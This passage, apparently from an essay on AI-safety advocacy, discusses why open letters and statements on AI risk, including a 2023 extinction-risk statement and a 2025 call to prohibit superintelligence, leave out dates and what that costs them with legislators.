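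thezvi thinks Soares is right about the danger but too harsh on the letter. Its authors left the wording vague on purpose, so that people could sign without agreeing on how large the risks were or whether the time to slow down had come. A blunter text would have had fewer signatures and probably fewer famous ones. The price is that nobody can tell from the signatures how many of the 1,224 employees feared extinction and how many were thinking about cyberattacks.

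Two other public statements set a priority or a condition instead of a date. In May 2023, researchers and company leaders said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*What open letters have been written about AI safety?*). A statement from October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. By the time the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter, it had been signed by more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right.

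Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2080 can both sign a text that gives no date, since it commits neither of them to a forecast that could prove wrong. But such a text doesn't give legislators a reason to vote this year instead of next, and advocates with short timelines most want to give them one.
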